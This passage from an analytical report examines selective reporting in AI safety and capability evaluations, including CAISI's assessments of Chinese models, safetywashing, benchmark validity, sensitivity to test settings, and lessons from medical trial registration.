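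| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

DeepSeek V4 matched Opus 4.6, then about two months old, in science and mathematics. It was 14 to 17 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which account for most of the lag.

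To combine the scores, CAISI used a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model i an ability θ and each task j a difficulty δ, and assumes that

probability that model i solves task j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

It then finds the values that best fit all the results and converts the abilities to a scale like Arena's. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI converted DeepSeek V4's rating into a lag by finding an American model of similar ability. That model was GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

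DeepSeek V4's rating has a margin of error of 28 points. If GPT-5 also rated about 800, the American frontier rose by roughly 200 points in the six months before Opus 4.6, so 28 points equals about one month of progress. The choice of tests matters much more, since it accounts for most of the difference between two months and eight. A single rating also doesn't show that DeepSeek V4 was nearly level in mathematics and far behind in hacking.

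CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2 counts as much as all three mathematics tests together. Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek V4 by 7.7 points under this weighting, compared with 4.8 in a plain average of the nine scores in the table. There is a good reason for CAISI's method, because three similar mathematics tests would otherwise count for a third of the result. Those tests are also nearly saturated, with most models scoring above 90%.

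Two of the three tests on which DeepSeek V4 did worst were not public. PortBench, which CAISI built, asks models to translate software between programming languages, and the ARC-AGI-2 questions came from a set that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps largely private. CAISI values such tests because developers cannot have trained on the questions, but outsiders cannot check whether PortBench suits American models. DeepSeek V4 trailed by a similar margin on ARC-AGI-2, which an independent body wrote, and on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of hacking puzzles, so the result doesn't depend on PortBench alone. CAISI estimated the CTF-Archive-Diamond score from only part of the test.

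CAISI says that it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance and "did not select benchmarks on the basis of results". It does not say when it committed, and a dated public record would be more convincing. CAISI did select by result for one chart, which shows the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported beside those from CAISI's own set on which DeepSeek V4 lags. CAISI explains this in the caption and gives the full table on the same page, but a reader who saw only the chart would overestimate the gap.

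When CAISI compared costs, it excluded every American model that did significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the unit of text that developers charge for. Only GPT-5.4 mini was left. CAISI wanted to compare models of similar ability, and GPT-5.4 mini's rating of 749 was close to DeepSeek V4's. But because the comparison leaves out expensive American models, it cannot show how much a customer would save by switching from one of them to DeepSeek. Straight Arrow News reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and expected to save millions of dollars.

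Even under this rule, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks compared, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI reported this as a key finding, although it contradicted the previous September's message that DeepSeek was more expensive.

### What the next assessment shows about bias

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from a Chinese company, makes deliberate bias look less likely. In its table of results, CAISI kept eight of the nine benchmarks from May, dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 had trailed Opus 4.6 by the most, and added ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. CAISI also ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

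CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to an American model released six months earlier, and its hacking ability similar to that of a model released only four months earlier. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2. An agency that wanted to prove American dominance could have left out or played down these results.

Some choices still favoured American models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any protections that Z.ai might add to its online service, but the American models had their developers' filters switched on for the safeguard tests. This may make GLM-5.2 look less safe than it is for Z.ai's customers. CAISI disclosed the difference, and the test is realistic for people who download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters, which anyone can do.

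UK AISI provides a partial outside check on CAISI's findings. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 for hacking ability and found that the gap between open-weight models (which anyone can download) and the leading closed ones had shrunk in 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes closed models. The British result is consistent with CAISI's finding that Chinese models are behind in hacking but getting closer, though it cannot confirm the eight-month estimate, which also covers other skills.

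The evidence that CAISI chose tests to make American models look better is therefore weak. Politicians told it which country's models to examine, and some of its comparisons are debatable, but its later reports include several results that did not suit those politicians.

### The June instruction and the July reports

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Its sources, whom it did not name, said the halt would last while the government carried out a new executive order. The White House did not deny this in the reply that the newspaper printed, and said that the whole administration was "working closely together". Yet CAISI published two assessments the following month:

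| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports the instruction to stop publishing |
| 26 June | A Republican senator asks the White House to let CAISI publish |
| 8 July | CAISI completes its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| 17 July | CAISI publishes that assessment |
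| 23 July | CAISI and UK AISI publish a joint assessment of Kimi K3 |
| 13 August | A Democratic congressman asks Lutnick to justify the halt |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research |

The instruction cannot have been a complete and lasting ban. It may have lapsed, or officials may have allowed these two reports as exceptions. Both concern Chinese models, which CAISI had been told to study in the AI Action Plan. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was far behind the best American models at hacking. An exception for Chinese models would itself be selective reporting, because the public would read about the weaknesses of foreign models but not American ones. No public document shows whether such an exception existed.

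CAISI (2026) lists its GLM-5.2 report as completed on 8 July and released on 17 July. The report includes Z.ai's stock market value on 17 July, so someone edited it after the listed completion date. Updating a market value is harmless, but without the earlier version, outsiders cannot tell whether anything else changed.

Model assessments seem to have stopped after July. NIST's news list in mid-November showed none later than the one on Kimi K3. However, the Associated Press overstated the centre's silence, since the same list includes its new guidance on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing.

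One possible reason for the silence is security. In *CAISI Letter*, the Republican senator Budd (2026) asks that CAISI's research be published where possible and explains that the executive order sets up a secret process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. As with the ratings of Afghan army units, secrecy is easier to justify for detailed findings than for summary scores. The security reason also does not apply to tests of censorship.

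Censorship results had already disappeared from CAISI's published evaluations. The September 2025 evaluation reported how often DeepSeek's models repeated Communist Party narratives, but the evaluation of DeepSeek V4, published a month before the reported halt, covered only ability and cost. The July assessments had no censorship results either. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House committee on competition with China, accused CAISI of refusing to publish such findings. It is not known whether CAISI withheld the results or stopped running the tests. The omission spared Chinese developers some embarrassment, so a wish to make American models look better cannot explain it.

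The unpublished red-teaming report is the best-supported example of withholding, because a participant has confirmed that it exists and was never released. The evidence for 2026 is a reported instruction followed later by a long silence, but nobody has publicly identified a finished assessment that officials suppressed. The two letters from Congress add little confirmation because both rely on press reports on this point.

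### Who the testers answer to

The Associated Press reported in November that officials at the renamed centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It relied on two former government officials, who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. The agency did not name the office or explain what informal reporting involves, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

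Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both are predictions, and there is no public evidence that the White House has changed a test result.

There is other evidence that independence has weakened. Burns's removal after four days is public knowledge and could make his successors wary of displeasing the White House, much as the dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics could affect its staff. In May the Department of Commerce deleted an announcement of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the department gave no explanation, and the Wall Street Journal's sources said that White House officials had ordered the deletion.

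Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that a new group, announced in October and led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, will coordinate federal work on AI and answer to Trump and his chief of staff. The announcement did not put the testing centre under this group, and it is unclear whether the informal reporting is connected to the group.

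The centre was never fully independent, because it belongs to a department whose head serves in the president's cabinet, but the White House now seems to supervise it more closely. The unnamed sources are less reliable about the reason for this change. According to the Wall Street Journal, some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence over model testing and thought the executive order had given CAISI's work to a new group. If the newspaper's sources were among those officials, they had a reason to describe a security measure as a power grab.

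## Tests that detect selection and substitution

Outsiders can check how closely a safety score correlates with general ability and whether a test measures the property it is named for. They can also check whether a result holds under other settings and how bad the missing results would have to be to cancel a reported gain. These checks can show that published figures may make a model look safer than it is, but they cannot identify a motive.

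### Correlation with general ability

Larger models with more training data do better on most tests, including some tests with a safety label. A developer can then present a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, devised a way to find the benchmarks that allow this:

1. Score a set of models on several capability benchmarks. Arrange the scores in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
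2. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. Each model's value on it is that model's capabilities score.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score and again by the safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is the benchmark's capabilities correlation.

If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, n is the number of models and no models tie, then

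correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite rankings give −100%.

Ren and colleagues applied the method to 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks. These are their main results:

| Safety area | Capabilities correlation |
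|---|---|
| Following human preferences | MT-Bench 78.7%; Chatbot Arena 62.1% |
| Ethics | ETHICS 82.2%; MACHIAVELLI −49.9%; sycophancy −66.8% |
| Bias | BBQ, answer in the text, 76.8%; Discrim-Eval 33.2%; CrowS-Pairs 28.5%; BBQ, answer not in the text, −37.3% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA 81.2% |
| Supervising models on hard questions | QuALITY 88.8%; GPQA 77.7% |
| Calibration | Brier score 95.5%; RMS calibration error 20.1% |
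| Resisting manipulated inputs | ANLI 81.5%; AdvGLUE 65.5%; AdvGLUE++ 45.8%; three jailbreak tests −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or hacking | WMDP −81.1% to −87.5% |

A negative figure means the more capable models did worse. The ethics results differ so much because ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise everyday moral norms, while MACHIAVELLI measures how ruthlessly a model plays text adventure games.

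Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly measured general ability. They compared each benchmark's correlation with general ability to the average correlation between capability benchmarks, which was 67.5%, and called anything below 40% low. The correlation for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by an AI model, is at or above that average, and the correlation for Chatbot Arena is just below it.

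The yardstick is slightly biased against the safety benchmarks, because two benchmarks usually correlate less with each other than either does with a summary of all twelve. The first principal component captured 71% of the variance in the capability scores, which implies that a typical capability benchmark had a correlation of about 84% with it. Both preference benchmarks fall below this, though MT-Bench is close. The estimates are also rough. With 26 models, a 95% confidence interval for Chatbot Arena's 62.1% runs from about 30% to 82%, and the true uncertainty is larger because many of the models belong to the same families.

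The two calibration measures show how a substitution could work. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. RMS calibration error measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better on both. Suppose an old model is right half the time and always says it is 50% sure, while a new model is right 90% of the time and always says it is 99% sure. Calibration error rises from 0 to 9 percentage points, but the Brier score improves from 0.25 to about 0.10. A developer that switched from calibration error to the Brier score could therefore report progress on calibration even though its model had become overconfident.

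A safety gain can be real even if scores on the safety test correlate strongly with capability. If more capable models make fewer false statements, users are better off, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues object to developers claiming separate progress on safety when the improvement would have come from scale anyway. An analyst can estimate how much of a gain capability does not explain. Suppose that among existing models, each extra point of capability goes with 3 more points on a safety test. If a new model is 2 points more capable and scores 10 points higher on the test, capability accounts for 6 of those points and something else for the other 4.

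Rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences between scores. If the weakest model scores 90.0 on a safety test, the strongest scores 90.5, and the rest fall between them in order of ability, the correlation is 100%. But a developer could gain only half a point by building a more capable model, and would have little reason to advertise so small a gain.

A low correlation with capabilities doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data from *Safetywashing* and found that many of the benchmarks with low capabilities correlations were also only weakly correlated with one another. Only the three jailbreak tests clearly agreed. The others may measure separate properties, or some of them may measure very little.

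### Newer models and unstable correlations

The models in *Safetywashing* are long out of date, but later studies have tested parts of its argument. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour agreed more closely with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety properties. The difference averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.06 among models released since October 2024. This supports the direction of the 2024 finding in *Safetywashing*, but the effect is weak.

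*PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether models tend to misuse dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. It measured ability with Arena ratings, which Ren and colleagues had examined as a supposed measure of alignment. The low correlation fits the earlier pattern, in which scores on tests of what a model tends to do correlated less with ability than scores on tests of what it knows.

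A capabilities correlation can change greatly depending on which models are tested. Wang, Han and colleagues (*Safety, or Just Capability?*, 2026) studied R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model to judge whether a record of an AI agent's actions is dangerous or harmless. They compared the share of harmless records that each model recognised as harmless with its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The correlation was 0.85 among their first nine models but 0.16 among twenty.

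The choice of metric matters as much. On the same twenty models, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising dangerous and harmless records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU. Ren and colleagues recommend that everyone who publishes a safety benchmark should report its capabilities correlation. A developer could pick models and a metric that produce a low correlation, so the rule would need to fix both in advance.

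### Whether a test measures the property in its name

In a review of construct validity, the reviewer first writes down the property a benchmark is supposed to measure, the task it sets, how it scores answers, and the claim based on the score. The reviewer then looks for anything other than that property that could produce the same score. To detect a substitution, the reviewer does this for both the old test and its replacement and compares the results.

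BBQ, a widely used benchmark of social bias, shows why the task matters. One question reads, "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype or reasoning badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ accuracy agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with a difference in average correlation of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

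Questions like the one about Maria may not be the main reason. Ren and colleagues had found a 76.8% correlation with ability for the BBQ questions whose text does contain the answer, and a negative correlation for the rest. A model can answer the first kind through ordinary reading comprehension. Whichever kind of question is the main reason, a developer could improve its BBQ accuracy with a model that reasons better but is no less biased. Desai and colleagues report that, among the benchmarks they tracked, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark reported for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They do not suggest that either company chose it to hide bias.

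A scoring rule can be at fault even when the task is sensible. R-Judge's main metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that it catches). In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

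That program would score higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, even though those five can tell a safe record from an unsafe one and the program cannot.

Another benchmark, AgentHarm, gives models harmful tasks and scores how much of each one they complete. A model that tries to do harm and fails therefore counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, at 0.89 out of 1. It was the worst of the 18 at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, getting 4% of them right. Its developer could have called it the safest or the least discerning of the group, depending on which benchmark they picked. Wang and colleagues point out that such disagreement does not make either benchmark invalid, because the two test different things.

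Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, carried out the largest review of this kind. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, narrowed them down with keywords and an AI model, and had 29 experts examine 445 that introduced a benchmark. They found that:

- 78% defined the property they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested
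- 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of it
- 27% chose at least some questions because they were easy to obtain
- 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models

Almost every paper reviewed had a weakness, so a developer could easily choose a flawed benchmark in good faith. A flaw alone is therefore weak evidence of biased selection. The evidence is stronger if the developer replaced a sound test with a weak one, or if all its weak tests favour its new model.

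Reviewers also disagree. When two people separately coded 46 of the papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An advocacy group and a developer could therefore honestly reach different verdicts on the same benchmark. Bean and colleagues mostly recorded whether a paper argued for its benchmark's validity, but a benchmark can be valid even if the paper doesn't argue for it. Only about 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, and the review left out tests that companies release without peer review, including many of those in system cards. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) looked specifically at 210 safety benchmarks and also reported significant shortcomings. It recommends that designers map what a benchmark cannot measure as well as what it can.

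When reviewers disagree about whether two tests measure the same property, model scores can help settle the dispute, because such tests should rank models in a similar order. Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks with the same label usually did this, but safety benchmarks often did not. The average correlation was 0.29 lower for safety, and the gap was wider among newer models. A developer that replaces one refusal test with another therefore cannot assume that the old and new scores are comparable. It could show readers how much the change matters by running both tests on the previous and new models for one release.

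The answer format of a safety benchmark can affect how it ranks models more than the property it is meant to measure does. Benchmarks in which an AI model grades free-form answers tended to rank models similarly, even when they were meant to measure different properties. A multiple-choice test of refusals ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like free-form tests of refusals. A developer can therefore change what it measures by switching the answer format, while keeping the same heading in its system card.

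### The same test under other settings

A published score comes from one combination of question wording, sampling settings, software and computing service. An auditor can list other combinations that a competent tester might have used, run the model under each one, and see where the published score ranks. If the developer's combination gives the highest of twelve scores, the auditor has some reason to suspect selection, because a combination chosen without regard to the result would give the highest score only one time in twelve.

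Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, published a newsletter post on how much the choices made in running a benchmark affect scores. One of its examples is GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Four widely used programs for running the test give models different instructions or use different default temperatures, which control how random the answers are. When Epoch varied both for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%.

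These differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied over a similar range when the settings stayed the same. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gave the range without this caveat, which makes the instructions seem more important than the evidence shows. An auditor who ran each setting once could easily mistake random variation for selection, so the method needs repeated runs.

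Settings have a clearer effect when a model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task in many steps. The agent software, or scaffold, supplies the tools and instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks, changing the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. With 500 tasks, 15 points is about five standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

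Retesting the old model matters most when a developer changes the scaffold between releases. Suppose an old model solved 60% of tasks with the old scaffold and a new model solves 70% with a new one. If the old model solves 68% with the new scaffold, only 2 of the 10 points come from the new model. The auditor has to test both models with both scaffolds, since a scaffold may suit one model better. A change that raises both scores equally would not change the reported gain.

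The service that runs a model can also distort its results. Epoch ran open models through different companies' services and found that some cut answers short or returned nothing. It counted these failures as wrong answers, which it does not do when scoring models for its public database. The Decoder, describing Epoch's chart, says that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond through some services and below 40% through others. In a safety test, cutting answers short could raise the score, because an incomplete answer may contain nothing harmful. Anthropic also found that a brief spike in memory use could end a task that the model would otherwise have completed, and then ran a set of agent tasks under six limits on computing resources.

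Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with scores from its own runs, which had standard errors of 2 to 3 points, and the newsletter post reports that the two match. This makes large exaggeration on that benchmark unlikely. It is weaker evidence against small exaggeration, because with a standard error of 2.5 points, Epoch's test would miss an inflation of 3 points almost four times out of five.

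Testers of dangerous abilities should look for the settings that bring out the most ability, so a score at the top of the range is not suspicious in these tests. The tests can understate ability by accident. Desai and colleagues used 1,000 questions from WMDP, which asks about knowledge relevant to weapons and hacking, and counted refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the questions, so its score reflects its willingness to answer more than its knowledge.

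Outsiders often cannot check for this because they have no access to a version of the model without safeguards. Auditors can also be selective, for example by trying thirty settings and publishing only the three that embarrass the developer. The remedy for selective reporting by either side is to preregister the settings.

### Bounds on the missing results

Even when nobody can rerun the missing tests, an analyst can work out how much they could change the result. The simplest case is a test that a developer only partly completed. According to Epoch's newsletter post, OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. If a model solves 70% of the 477 tasks, its score on all 500 would be between 66.8% (if it failed the other 23) and 71.4% (if it solved them all). Omitting so few tasks can change the score only slightly.

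The same reasoning works for missing tests. Suppose a developer reported ten safety tests for its last model and reports six of them for its new one, with an average gain of 4 points. If the average change on the four missing tests is m, then

average change on all ten = (6 × 4 + 4 × m) / 10 = 2.4 + 0.4m

If each of the four missing changes lies between −10 and +10 points, the true average lies between −1.6 and +6.4. The true average would be zero if the four missing scores fell by 6 points on average. The analyst can then ask whether a fall of that size is plausible.

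If none of the four missing tests has ever moved by more than 5 points between releases, the average change across all ten probably lies between +0.4 and +4.4 points, which would mean the model has improved overall. A test's maximum score can also limit how much the average could have risen, though not how much it could have fallen. If the old model scored 97% on each missing test, none of them could have risen by more than 3 points. Assuming that none fell by more than 10 points, the true average change would then be between −1.6 and +3.6 points.

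The selection arithmetic given earlier provides another check. A developer that ran all ten tests on a model that had not really changed and published the best six could expect an average gain of 4 points only if the random changes in scores had a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. Noise of that size is unlikely on tests with thousands of questions but quite possible on tests with fifty.

Each missing result that an outsider can fill in narrows the range of possible averages. If one of the four missing tests is public and an outsider finds that the new model lost 2 points on it, the true average change lies between −0.8 and +5.2 points. Scores on the other three would then have to fall by an average of 7.3 points to cancel the gain.

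Wang and colleagues calculated bounds for their own results. On InjecAgent, a prompt injection benchmark, they could score only valid replies, and one model gave valid replies to just 38.7% of the items. If such a model resisted 90% of the attacks in its valid replies, its resistance across all items could range from 35% to 96%, so a table that showed only the 90% would be accurate but almost useless as a measure of overall resistance.

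Bounds can also show whether a conclusion depends on missing scores. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks, after adjusting for general knowledge, but two models had no AgentHarm score. When they tried every combination of possible scores for those two models, the correlation stayed positive, between 0.46 and 0.78. However, when they gave both models a high safety score of 0.90, the 95% interval ran from −0.22 to 0.90, so they could no longer rule out a correlation of zero.

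The method works only if outsiders know which tests are missing. They can compare a new system card with the previous one, but that won't reveal a test that the developer ran and left out of both. The tests must also be the same in both cards. If the developer made one of the six easier, part of the 4-point gain comes from that change, regardless of the results on the missing four. And an average treats all tests as equally important, so it could rise even if the model became much more willing to help with a biological weapon. For the most serious dangers, it is better to calculate bounds for each missing test separately.

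### Why counting favourable results suits system cards poorly

Researchers in psychology and medicine sometimes check for selective reporting by looking at the pattern of results across many studies. One tool is the p-curve, a chart of the significant p-values from those studies. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

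If there is no real effect, p-values are spread evenly, so half of the significant ones should be below 0.025. If there is a real effect and each study has an 80% chance of detecting it, about 89% of the significant p-values should be below 0.025. If the significant p-values in a literature are spread evenly or pile up just under 0.05, the findings look lucky or adjusted. Ambulance times bunch just under eight minutes in a similar way.

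Six results from a system card are too few for this test. Even if the model had not improved, five or more of six significant p-values would fall below 0.025 about 11% of the time. Rejecting the hypothesis of no improvement at the 5% level would therefore require all six to be below 0.025. If the improvement were real and each test had an 80% chance of detecting it, that would happen only about half the time.

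The results in a card are also rarely independent, and many cards give no p-values. A developer that drops an unflattering test is unlikely to use 0.05 as its cutoff. It may drop any result that looks worse than last time or misses a pass mark, and the p-curve is not designed to detect that.

A related test compares the number of significant results with the number that the studies should have produced. If ten tests each had a 50% chance of detecting an improvement, about five should succeed. Nine or more would succeed only about 1% of the time, so that result would suggest that someone had left out failures. But the chance of detecting an improvement depends on its size. If the new model is much safer, each test may have a 95% chance of success, and nine successes out of ten would be unsurprising. The analyst would therefore need to know the true improvement to judge whether there were too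 many reported successes.

A regulator could do better if it collected the same comparisons from dozens of releases, along with the number of questions in each test. Pooling existing system cards would also produce many results, but they would come from different tests with different pass marks.

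## Rules meant to limit selection and the evidence on them

Most rules against selective reporting make people commit to a test before they know its result, disclose every result afterwards, or hand some of the choices to an outsider. Medicine has used such rules long enough for researchers to measure what changed. AI developers have only begun to adopt them, and there is hardly any evidence yet on how they affect safety reports.

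### Antidepressants in the regulator's files and in the journals

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the plan for each trial before it starts and the results afterwards. For a long time, it could then publish whichever trials it liked. Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files with medical journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008):

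| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals published 51 of these 74 trials, and 48 of the 51 (94%) seemed positive. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 (51%) positive. The drugs still beat a placebo in the FDA's data, but their average effect was 32% larger in the journals.

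The FDA had the full results, but that did little to help doctors who relied on journals. If AI developers filed every safety result confidentially with a regulator, the public could be in the same position. The files would still be useful later, because researchers could check published results against them, as Turner and colleagues did with the FDA's reviews. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials to journals or journals had rejected them. Developers publish their own system cards, so it is clear who left out any missing result.

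The number of missing trials depends on what counts as publication. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, found that only nine had never been published anywhere. Another 23 had appeared only in papers that pooled several trials, and those papers gave separate results against placebo for just 22% of the trials published this way. An AI developer could similarly hide a bad score by publishing only an average across its safety tests.

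Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants in a follow-up with the same title. In the meantime, leading journals had announced that they would refuse unregistered trials, and Congress had made public registration compulsory. Companies had published 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%) as negative. For the older drugs, the follow-up counted 4 of 37 (11%), and the original study counted 3 of 36. The journals' exaggeration of the average effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations, and disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

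Turner and colleagues think the new rules contributed a lot to the improvement, but acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have caused much of it anyway. The sample is also small, and all eight of the badly reported trials concerned two of the four drugs. For the other two, the journal articles matched the FDA's files.

### What registration changed

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) also compared results before and after registration, using 55 large heart trials of drugs and supplements that a US government institute had funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, after a public registry had opened, only 2 (8%) did.

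Registration could explain much of this fall, because it stops researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on another cardiovascular outcome, which they might once have presented as the main one. But by then a new drug also had to beat better ordinary care, and researchers may already have found the treatments with large effects. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo had not changed, and trials with industry funding were no more likely to report a benefit.

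Registered reports go further than registration. A journal reviews the study plan and agrees to publish the result before the researchers collect any data, so neither side can drop a disappointing finding. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

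Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, and many of the registered reports were replications of earlier studies. Excluding replications raises the figure only to about 50%. Researchers were not randomly assigned to a format, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from the format itself.

### Registration that nobody checks

A registry has little effect if nobody compares it with what researchers publish. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 antidepressant trials, of which the FDA judged 52 negative. Researchers published 25 of those 52, but made ten of the 25 look positive by leaving out or switching outcomes. Readers could not have detected this without the FDA's files.

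In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared the planned and reported outcomes of all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals had endorsed a guideline requiring researchers to report every planned outcome and declare any change. The team found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the trials (87%).

Not all of these lapses were serious. Thirteen trials failed to report at least one main outcome, and most of the other problems concerned secondary outcomes. Researchers had correctly reported only 55% of the secondary outcomes and had added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the changes flattered the treatments, so 87% is a rate of undeclared changes and does not measure how many of the trials were biased. The guideline allows researchers to change their plans if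 they declare the changes, as Goldacre's team did when it added two measures at the end of its own study.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter they received, and the *New England Journal* said it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. Government enforcement was also weak. Turner and colleagues note that US authorities had failed to collect more than $5 billion in fines that had built up under the law on reporting trials.

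Checking one trial took the team one to seven hours. A system card may contain dozens of tests, so someone would have to pay for the work. The checker would also need the original plan, but the team found a public protocol written before the trial for only 29 of the 67 trials.

### Keeping ministers away from the figures

Unlike registration, the UK's rules for official statistics deal with a leader who wants to delay a bad number or prepare the public for it. Statisticians normally announce the date of a release at least four weeks ahead, so the public can see if it is delayed. The chief statistician of each department, not the minister, has authority over the content and timing.

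Under a 2008 order, ministers and officials can see the UK government's figures no more than 24 hours before everyone else. The Office for National Statistics, the country's largest producer of statistics, stopped giving ministers early access to its figures in July 2017. Supporters of early access say ministers need time to prepare accurate answers. Critics say it gives ministers a head start in shaping the news and creates opportunities for leaks.

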